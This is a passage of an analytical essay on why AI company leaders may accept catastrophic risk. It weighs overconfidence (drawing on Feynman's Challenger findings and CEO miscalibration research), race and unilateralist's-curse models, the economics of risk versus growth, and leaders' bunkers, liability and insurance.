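| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
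| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave a figure at least a hundred times lower than the independent engineer's, so this wasn't simply a case of engineers knowing better than managers.

Feynman also looked at the record of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and great care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle's later record supported the engineers' estimate. The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two of them killed the crew. If the flights were independent, the chance of at least two such losses would be about 39% at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers'.

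The managers were confident because the O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets, had held on earlier flights even when hot gas eroded them. The erosion once reached a third of the way through a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would hold until a cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the rings weren't designed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so they couldn't be confident that it wouldn't be three times deeper on the next one.

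NASA also came to treat flights that returned safely as evidence that the risk was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint when he jokes that Amodei's strategy relies on our history of pulling through at the last minute, "like Inspector Clouseau".

Feynman investigated a single organisation after a disaster, drawing on certification records, testimony, and interviews with managers and engineers, some of them informal. Investigators don't usually look for overconfidence in programmes that have gone well. But NASA had put its confidence in writing before the disaster, in a February 1985 document stating that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

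Even so, Feynman wasn't sure that the managers believed their own figure, so it may not show overconfidence. He thought they might have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or might sincerely have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Feynman also thought NASA's checking of the shuttle's flight software was of the highest quality, which supports Amodei. Programmers checked the code line by line, then in larger and larger sections. An independent group then tried to break it, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious. The group had found only about six. This is a good example of operational excellence, and embedded evaluators could do a similar job at AI companies.

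Engineers usually study an engine's materials first, then test small parts, and only then build the whole engine. But they put the shuttle's main engine together all at once, with relatively little study of its components, so the faults were harder to trace and more expensive to fix. AI models seem more like this engine than like the shuttle's software, because developers train a whole model and then try to find out what it can do and what is wrong with it. They can test it very carefully, as NASA's engineers tested their engine, but careful testing is a poor substitute for knowing how the parts work.

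### Overconfident executives

*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) studied chief executives at 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they persistently held on to their stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. Executives can't sell the options, and their savings and careers already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should use the options fairly early and put the money elsewhere.

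The main version of the test in *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) identifies any chief executive who ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were at least 40% above the option's fixed purchase price, such as an option to buy at $100 when the shares traded at $140. About 20% of chief executives met this standard in the original sample, and about 40% in later data.

On average, the executives earned no significant extra return over the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, which counts against the idea that they held on because they knew something good about their company. Their companies' investment also rose and fell more closely with the cash on hand.

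Malmendier and Tate explain this with a model. Let *R*(*I*) be the expected return on an investment of *I*. If the interest rate is zero, a well-calibrated executive invests until the last dollar returns one dollar, or *R*′(*I*) = 1. An overconfident executive overrates the return by a fraction Δ and, if he has enough cash, keeps investing until *R*′(*I*) = 1/(1 + Δ). If Δ is 25%, his last dollar returns only 80 cents. When he is short of cash, he invests less than he would like, because he thinks the market undervalues his company and he doesn't want to sell new shares at that price.

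Researchers still disagree about whether holding vested options is a good measure of overconfidence. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* compared the measure with detailed personality assessments and found that executives who held their options had many traits usually associated with overconfident people, including lower general ability. Bayat, in *Does CEOs’ holding of vested options measure overconfidence?*, rejects the measure because conditions in the company and the market explain much of the behaviour. Malmendier and Tate themselves report a correlation of only 0.56 between two versions of the measure built from different databases.

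Finance chiefs have also shown overprecision in a more direct test. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected 13,346 forecasts of the next year's stock market return, mostly from chief financial officers, between 2001 and 2011. Respondents gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between these figures 80% of the time, but did so only 36.3% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, when historical returns would have justified about 42. Usually only 5% to 8% of those contacted replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

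*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,800 such forecasts and found no systematic bias in the predicted returns, so the forecasters weren't simply optimists. But their ranges were again far too narrow, and this overprecision was worst when the market was most uncertain. This is worrying for AI, where developers are forecasting something much less familiar than the stock market. It should also worry Yudkowsky and Soares, who are making confident predictions too about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

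### How far the comparison with AI holds

There are reasons to expect AI founders to be more overconfident than most people. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take large risks and so either reach the top or lose their jobs, while less confident managers stay in the middle ranks. Others have used a similar argument to explain why overconfidence persists among entrepreneurs.

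Selection could also make developers overconfident, even if none of them is optimistic by temperament. Suppose building a certain system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and ten equally competent, unbiased people estimate that risk at between 2% and 20%. If the three with the lowest estimates start companies and the other seven decide the system is too dangerous to build, the founders will underestimate the risk on average.

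At least one founder's public estimates don't fit this case very well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company, said 20%. In a 2023 survey, only 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The questions differed, but Amodei is clearly not at the optimistic end. Altman has also called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

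NASA's managers gave the most reassuring figure of anyone Feynman consulted. Amodei, by contrast, published a 20,000-word warning, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Even Yudkowsky and Soares say they appreciate his openness, though they think he was disingenuous to compare AI to cars and airplanes in testimony to Congress when he thought the risk was so high. Some AI company staff say their executives are out of touch, but this isn't the same as two groups giving very different figures for the same machine, as happened at NASA.

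A leader can give a high estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe and still be overconfident about his own company. Suppose he thinks the risk is 40% if a rival builds superintelligence first and 5% if his company does, and he considers the two equally likely. His overall estimate of 22.5% suggests that he takes the risk seriously, but he justifies his company's work with the 5% estimate, which could be far too low. Malmendier and Tate note that people who choose a project themselves tend to believe they can control its outcome.

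The research on stock options is harder to apply, because an executive who is too optimistic about profits isn't necessarily too optimistic about safety. That research also predicts that overconfident executives will be reluctant to sell new shares, and Anthropic has registered to sell new shares to the public. This is only weak evidence that its leaders aren't overconfident about the company's value, because Anthropic may need the money too badly to wait.

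The closest parallel with NASA may be in how safety standards change. Feynman found that when engineers couldn't meet the original criteria in time for the launch schedule, people altered the criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so the shuttle could still fly. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments in the same way, at the last minute when it can't meet them. Karnofsky in effect answers that companies should expect to revise early rules because they wrote them before they knew much. It matters whether a company changed a rule because it had learned that the rule was wrong or because it was about to miss a deadline, but the two can look the same from outside.

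## The case that developers know the risk and accept it

A developer could judge the danger correctly and build anyway. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Leaders who thought the risk was negligible would have little reason to want a pause.

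Amodei gives two reasons for building AI despite the risk. He wrote in September that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Someone might accept one reason and reject the other.

### If we stop, someone less careful will build it

Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that a careful company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is true only if rivals would build the technology anyway, if the careful company is safer than they are, and if its entry doesn't speed up the race too much.

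Suppose there are only careless developers, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% (all the numbers here are invented). A careful developer joins them. Its own system would carry a 5% risk, and it has an even chance of finishing first, so the overall risk falls to 12.5%. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, its risk might rise to 12% and theirs to 28%, which puts the overall risk back at 20%. And if the careless developers would otherwise have given up, the careful one has created a risk that wouldn't have existed.

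The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how he realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after coming to think he had overestimated the German threat.

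AI developers know more about their rivals than Rotblat knew about Germany, and most of what they know suggests the rivals would continue. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump also insists the United States can't afford to lose the race to China. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they develop. Hassabis also supported the call, but Outlook India reports that Google DeepMind isn't endorsing a slowdown.

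How soon rivals would catch up matters a great deal. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would gain little time by stopping alone. But Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of everyone else, with China far behind. If he is right, the two companies could gain much more time by stopping together, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. So "someone else will build it" is a fairly good reason for one company to continue, but a much weaker reason for both leaders to continue. They can't simply agree to stop, though, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

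### When rivals would stop too

The economists Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily stop advancing their technology. In their model, stopping is permanent, and a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Every advance at the frontier adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When that risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

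Two rival firms can both stop racing if each sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 2% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. Past that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would rather stop too. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and do the same, so neither goes further. But if firms find out too slowly, they may both race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each strongly suspects that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop.

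A developer that assumes its rivals will continue can therefore help make them continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms pace themselves when the risk is high and race when it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, they could do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

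Both models assume that firms know how dangerous the technology is. Two firms that underestimated the danger would race when better-informed firms would stop, and each could truthfully say that it was only responding to the other. This makes it harder to tell misjudgement from knowing acceptance.

Real people don't always calculate like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money straight away, but added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices seemed to come from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just from a taste for risk. The players weren't running companies and their choices put only themselves at risk, but the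 result suggests that people in a race can take a known risk without deciding it was worth taking.

### Racing to the precipice

The argument also holds only if the careful developer stays careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei's worry is genuine but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei isn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Anthropic has also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Embedded evaluators could check how careful the company is, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. He writes that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company.

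Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a reason to doubt it even for a company with excellent intentions. In their model, how careful a team is depends on the race it is in:

- There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
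- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety costs speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

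If a team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the cut gains the team *seε*/*μ*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the team chooses total safety.

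With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams in the model accept this risk without being overconfident, because each knows how high it is and none can do better for itself by being more careful.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for the same *μ* and *e*:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
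| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams mean less danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *μ* = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

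Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and in a close race it gives up more safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh mostly favour openness because the firms in their model can watch each other and respond, whereas Armstrong's teams choose only once. The models also concern somewhat different information. Letting companies see whether a rival has stopped may reduce the danger, while letting them see that it is only a month behind may increase it.

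The risk also depends on enmity. With five ignorant teams, it drops from 60% to 20% if *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. This is awkward for a developer that justifies building AI by how terrible a rival's victory would be, because that belief makes it worth giving up safety to win.

One can also use the model to test whether a careful newcomer helps. With four teams that don't know anyone's capability, and again with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a fifth team joins and behaves like the rest, it rises to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that refuses to give up any safety, but their equations extend to one. If the fifth team were like this, it would win only about 4% of the time, and the others would cut their own safety slightly because of the extra competition, so the chance of disaster would stay at almost exactly 50%.

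Such a team can't persuade its rivals to become safer or publish safety research that makes precautions easier to take, so the model doesn't refute Amodei's "race to the top". But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing takes time and resources away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which would make it harder for good practices to spread.

### The unilateralist's curse

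Developers who all wanted only the common good and weren't racing could still build something they shouldn't. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement.

Suppose a planned AI system has a true 10% risk of causing a catastrophe. Five developers estimate the risk independently. Their errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each will build the system if its estimate is below 5%. (This allows a few impossible estimates below zero, which don't affect the point.)

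- A developer builds if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low. The chance of this is about 16%.
- The chance that at least one of the five builds is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%.

None of these developers is biased, and the average of many such estimates would be very close to 10%. But every developer that builds has underestimated the risk by at least half, and their average estimate is 2.4%. In this example, they think they are knowingly accepting a small risk when they are taking a large one.

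Amodei could still be subject to the unilateralist's curse despite his high public estimate of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues define the curse by the overall value of an action, so a developer could estimate the risk correctly and still go wrong by overrating the benefits. The curse is weaker if developers make the same mistakes, as they might if they read the same research. If their errors were identical, the chance that any of them builds would return to 16%.

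The curse also helps produce the careless rival that developers worry about. Once the developer with the lowest estimate of the risk starts building, the other four could then join the race, even though they correctly judged the system too dangerous, by arguing that a company that takes the danger less seriously is already building it.

Agreements to stop have the same problem in reverse. If a pause works only when every developer joins, the one most optimistic about AI can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as a form of the curse.

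One remedy is for each developer to ask what it should conclude if it turned out to be the only one willing to build. In the example, if each developer built only when its own estimate was below about 0.9%, the chance that anyone builds would fall back to 16%. Developers could also pool their evidence, though in Armstrong's model sharing information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

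*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to hold back. People who act against the majority are sometimes right, and a rule that stopped them would also stop a lot of progress. This objection is much stronger when people can undo a mistake. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released no more than about two dozen European rabbits in Australia, saying that a few "could do little harm", and the country has never got rid of them.

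### How much risk the benefits could justify

The other reason for accepting the risk is that AI may do enough good to justify it. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk *δ* of killing everyone, and that society can stop using it at any time. He values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times that person's annual consumption. If *δ* is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth continuing. If *δ* is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should never start.

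As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with a year's consumption, so at some point they should stop. In symbols, they stop when

*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*, *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it, and *g* is the growth rate. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10, so they stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

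How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which Jones measures with *γ*, the curvature of utility. At *γ* = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so there is a limit to how much wellbeing money can add. With *δ* at 1%, society should use the AI for 40 years if *γ* is 1, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

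Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society either takes the whole risk at once or does without AI and keeps growing at 2% a year. These are the largest risks of extinction worth taking:

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

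If *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, but longer lives can. Jones explains that extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. His assumption is very generous, since halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. But it means that Amodei's hope of curing most major diseases is a much better reason for taking the risk than his hope of faster growth. At *γ* = 2, the 10% to 25% he has given for a catastrophe would be far too high for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubled lifespans. (His figure covers more than extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

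Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to say whether AI should be shut down. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people would consider extinction worse and accept less risk of it. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. An online extension of Jones's paper *‘The AI Dilemma’* added the option to pause, and after the extension's author corrected a coding error in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases. This supports Amodei's case for slowing down better than it supports building at full speed.

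A developer that gives both reasons also can't count all the cures as a benefit of its own work, because if rivals would build AI anyway, most of the cures would arrive without it. It could claim the whole benefit only if AI wouldn't exist without it, and then it would also be responsible for the whole risk.

### Risking other people's lives

Even if a developer knows the true risk, has weighed the benefits properly, and is right that building is better on balance, it is still risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. A surgeon who is right that an operation is worth the danger still needs the patient's permission.

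Permission matters even more because reasonable people would disagree about how much risk to accept, so no developer can make the right choice for everyone. Jones notes that poorer people would accept larger gambles than rich people because they have more to gain from higher living standards, and that cautious people would accept smaller ones. Offered fast growth at a 10% risk, someone with a risk aversion (*γ*) of 1 should accept and someone with a *γ* of 2 should refuse.

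Developers could reply that nobody can ask eight billion people, and that we accept many risks without being asked, such as aircraft flying over our houses. But we usually accept those risks because a public authority has set limits on them. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) similarly suggests that people who disagree with the group should defer to laws and other institutions when deciding what to do, even if they keep their own opinion about who is right. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and he wants to slow down partly to leave time for public debate.

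An American developer could also point out that the elected president opposes a slowdown. That is some evidence of public permission, but people in other countries, who could not vote for him, would face the same catastrophe.

Holding back also affects people without their consent, including patients who might die of a disease that AI could have cured. And if rivals would build AI anyway, everyone faces a risk they didn't agree to, no matter what a careful developer does. A developer that lowers that risk can justify itself to the people it endangers. But it has decided on their behalf that it is safer than its rivals, which may have decided the same about themselves.

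## Whether leaders expect to escape the harm themselves

A leader who accepts a risk on everyone's behalf may do so because he thinks money, a shelter or his position would protect him. This explains his conduct only if he believes the danger is real, expects to suffer less than other people, and is less careful as a result. Most of the published evidence is about whether leaders have prepared for disaster, and much less of it is about whether those preparations changed how they build AI.

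Escaping physical harm, for example by sheltering from a pandemic, is also different from being protected against lawsuits or financial loss, and neither substitutes for the other. Leaders who judge the overall danger correctly can still be overconfident about their own escape if they wrongly believe their shelters would work.

### Shelters and supplies

The most direct evidence comes from Altman himself. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, potassium iodide, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to (reprinted in SFist, 2016). He and his friends had been discussing a synthetic virus, AI that attacks people, and nuclear war over scarce resources. Nothing on his list is specific to AI. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, and his plan to fly to the investor Peter Thiel's house in New Zealand was for a pandemic.

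Altman also told Business Insider by email that most of his friends didn't think the world would end, only that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", which is much the same reason people insure their houses. His mother told The New Yorker that he would look up a headache online and she would have to reassure him that it wasn't meningitis, according to an extract on the blog Afflictor. So the supplies may reflect a tendency to worry more than a plan to survive a disaster caused by his own technology.

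Later articles tie these supplies to AI much more closely than Altman did. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) describes them as something he can turn to after an "AI-inflicted armageddon", but quotes the same interview. According to Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), the German magazine Spiegel reported in November 2026 that AI leaders were acquiring shelters, weapons and medicines. For Altman, the report still relied on what he had said in 2016, when OpenAI was less than a year old.

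The journalist Karen Hao reported in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told colleagues at a 2023 meeting, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally at least as capable as people). NDTV adds that he raised the idea more than once. Hao's account is hearsay from people who were present, and neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered when Fortune (2025) asked for comment.

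By that account, Sutskever thought governments would badly want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who built it would need a bunker to protect them from other people, not from a hostile AI. This is still the closest of these reports to the claim, because he expected AGI to bring danger and wanted his colleagues to be safe from it. But Fortune also describes him as safety-minded, so it would be odd to conclude that the prospect of a bunker had made him careless.

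Other reports are even harder to connect with AI. Wired reported in 2023 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was building a roughly 5,000-square-foot underground space in Hawaii. Harrison Dupré notes that Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker, and doesn't suggest that he built it because of AI. Thiel is an investor and doesn't run a frontier AI developer. He became a New Zealand citizen in 2011 and later tried to build a partly buried lodge there, but the local authorities refused permission in 2022, according to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando para o fim* (2026).

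Exame also repeats an estimate by Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of "apocalypse insurance", even if only a discreet house abroad. Hoffman is well connected, but his figure is a guess. If it is about right, many people who are as rich as the AI leaders who own shelters, but have never built an AI system, have made similar preparations. Exame mentions war, climate disasters and public anger over inequality among the billionaires' reasons.

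A shelter is also weak evidence of its owner's beliefs because it costs him so little. Exame reports that one manufacturer's shelters cost from €7.5 million to $40 million. For someone with $20 billion, the most expensive model costs 0.2% of his fortune, the equivalent of $200 for someone with $100,000. Plenty of people would spend $200 to guard against a danger they thought very unlikely, or on a precaution they doubted would work.

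### Who would pay for the damage

Company law protects leaders from much of the financial loss if their company causes a catastrophe. A company is legally separate from its owners, so if it goes bankrupt because it owes more than it has, the shareholders normally lose only the value of their shares. Executives may have to pay for their own wrongdoing, but not usually for the company's debts.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage (the numbers are invented). The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 billion would be worth the cost to society but not to shareholders.

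The shareholders could bear all of $300 billion in damage, and they would have good reason to prevent it if they expected a court to make the company pay. Limited liability therefore matters most for harms that exceed the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November share offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that valuation, it could cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in cyber damage that Amodei warned about in September. But its value would probably collapse after such an event, and it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

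Insurance could cover some of the gap, but very little is available for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy that covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one AI insurer said that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic told its investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

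Insurers are wary because one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. If 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim and the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims, costing $10 million, and would almost never see more than 25. If the businesses all use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, costing $1 billion. The average cost is the same in both cases, but 1,000 claims would ruin an insurer with $25 million in reserve.

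An executive at the insurance broker Aon also said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that set off thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Many insurers have decided to avoid the risk. A standard form that came into use in January 2026 lets them exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. By the middle of the year, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

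An uninsured developer has to pay for damage itself until its money runs out, which should make it more careful about moderate harms. But it also avoids an outside check, because insurers often test a model before they agree to cover it. Victims bear any losses the developer can't pay for. Some industry officials want the US government to act as a backstop, which would move part of those losses to taxpayers.

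### A bad bet that is good for the person who makes it

Unequal shares of gain and loss can make a leader take a risk that is bad for society, even if he estimates it perfectly. Suppose building a system brings a certain gain of 5 and a 10% chance of losing 100. The leader takes four-fifths of the gain and would bear one-fifth of the loss. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
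|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4 | 10% × 20 = 2 | +2 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 10% × 80 = 8 | −7 |
| Society as a whole | 5 | 10% × 100 = 10 | −5 |

The bet would be bad for the leader only if he bore more than two-fifths of the loss. He already knows the danger is 10%, so correcting his estimate wouldn't change his mind, but making him bear more of the loss or keep less of the profit would.

Nobody knows what the real shares are, but Anthropic's stock market debut gives some idea of the gains. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares at $83 each, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as the company's seven founders. The sale raised about $1.96 billion before fees, an average of $280 million per founder, so they are unlikely to be poor whatever happens to Anthropic now.

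Even so, the founders sold little of what they own. Each is worth more than $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, so the average sale was less than 1.4% of a founder's fortune. They may have to hold the rest for up to a year, and a disaster that destroyed the company would wipe out most of it. They have also pledged to give 80% of their personal equity to charity. This weakens the case that they are motivated by money, though giving away $16 billion would also bring each of them a good deal of influence.

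Leaders' positions might also protect them. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share that carries no right to profits, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake chooses a majority of the directors, but Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely, and thinks they could overrule the trust with the employees' support. So the founders have far more say than the public in how much danger they face. The person in charge of the most capable AI might also expect it to defend him, but he couldn't rely on that if nobody can control it.

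### Harms that nobody could sit out

Expecting to escape harm can't explain why leaders would accept a risk of extinction or permanent AI control, since those would harm them too. It could explain a relaxed attitude to a severe pandemic, a collapse of the power grid or a financial crisis, which some people could survive in comfort. Altman's New Zealand plan is relevant because AI might help someone cause a pandemic.

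Self-interest could still play some part in accepting a risk of extinction. A founder risks one life, like everyone else, but stands to gain billions. Jones's model of risk and consumption suggests that the money alone shouldn't tempt him much, because he is already rich. Using Jones's value of life and a *γ* of 2, and ignoring economic growth, an average American should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth. Someone who already spends 100 times as much should accept at most about a one-in-700 chance. These limits depend heavily on *γ*. At a *γ* of 1, the same rich person would accept a 6% chance of death just to double his spending. Neither calculation includes fame, power or the satisfaction of being first, which may matter more to a founder than more money.

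Leaders also have families and friends, and a shelter has limited room for them. A leader who survived would have to live in whatever world the disaster left behind, possibly as the person everyone blamed for it. Damage to a leader's reputation can cost the company money too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the filing also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk to investors.

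Owning a shelter doesn't show that a leader expects it to work, or that he has become less careful because of it. People who prepare for a disaster usually still want to avoid it. A shelter may make some leaders more willing to take risks, but testing this would require comparing them with similar leaders who don't have one. Nobody has made that comparison for AI leaders, and there are too few of them for the result to mean much.

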